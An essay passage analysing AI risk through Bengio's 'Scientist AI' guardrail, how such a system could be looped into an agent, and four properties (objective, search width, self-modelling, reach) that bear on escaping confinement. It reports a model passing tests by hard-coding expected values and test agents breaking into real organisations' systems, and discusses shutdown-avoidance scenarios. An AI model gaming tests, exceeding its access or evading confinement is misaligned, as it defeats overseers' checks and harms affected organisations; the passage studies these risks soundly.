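Anyone could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. This loop needs no change to the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it. Karnofsky's separable steps make the conversion easier, since anyone who can replace execution with display can also switch execution back on.

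The Scientist AI is also intended to serve as a guardrail. An ordinary agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough. The guardrail therefore does affect the world, at least by preventing some actions. It should be trustworthy because its objective is to estimate accurately, regardless of whether the agent gets to act.

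Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because extra computation brings it closer to the correct probabilities, which are the single best solution to its training objective. They describe this as a guarantee in the limit, but no real training run reaches the limit, so a large network trained to explain data could still learn some other kind of search along the way. Even a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous if it told someone malicious how to build a weapon.

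### Four properties that carry risk

These arguments are easier to compare if "internal" is replaced by four separate questions about a system.

A search pushes towards whatever its objective refers to. The delivery program that scored plans and the one that scored messages had the same screen and the same manager, but only the second could score higher by hiding the school. An objective can also refer to something narrower than its designers intended. If Anyone Builds It quotes Anthropic's report that its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed tests by returning the expected values instead of writing a general solution to the problem.

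How wide a search is depends on the kinds of option it includes, not on how many there are. There are infinitely many estimates of the square root of two and an astronomical number of possible chess games, but both searches are narrow because one considers only numbers and the other only sequences of chess moves. A search over arbitrary plans or programs is wide even if it examines only ten, because one of them might involve buying computers or persuading a manager.

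Bostrom's and Armstrong's scenarios depend partly on whether the system models its own operation. Unless it represents itself as something people can copy, upgrade or switch off, it can't work out that these actions would affect its objective. UCT's record of how often it has tried each move models the search only in a very limited sense, and contains nothing about the computer running the search.

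How much damage a system's mistake can do depends on what its outputs can reach. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software had no plans and no concept of itself, but it sent orders straight to the market.

Confinement limits only a system's reach. Knight Capital's losses show that this is worthwhile even for simple software, but whether a system would look for ways around its confinement depends on the other three properties: a wide search, a model of itself and an objective about the outside world. A confined program with all three has a reason to affect whoever reads its output, while one with a narrow search and a narrow objective would do little to get around its confinement.

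Developers may also fail to build the boundary they intend. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. These cases are evidence that an intended boundary can fail. They are not evidence that an optimiser such as gradient descent will act outside its own data, because the agents had tools for running code and using networks, which a bare optimiser lacks.

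### Verdict on the examples

| | Objective refers to | Options searched | Models its own operation | Outputs can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root loop | a formula | numbers | no | whoever uses the number |
| Training run, drilling network | errors on ten fixed points | settings of 23 weights and biases | no | drilling decisions |
| Training run, large language model | errors on text, or people's ratings | settings of billions of weights, which may include networks that plan | no, but the trained model might | everyone who uses the model |
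| Chess program | positions in a game | legal moves | no, or only a count of its simulations | the board |
| Route planner | predicted travel time | routes on a map | no | traffic |

The chess program and the route planner would stay fairly safe if they moved the pieces or drove the car themselves. They could still make ordinary errors, which in a car can kill people, but neither would start looking for more processors. A large training run is the exception among the examples. Its own steps are as confined as those of the square-root loop, but it can produce a model that scores high on all four properties. Knowing that training changed only numbers in memory is not enough to tell whether that model is safe to use.
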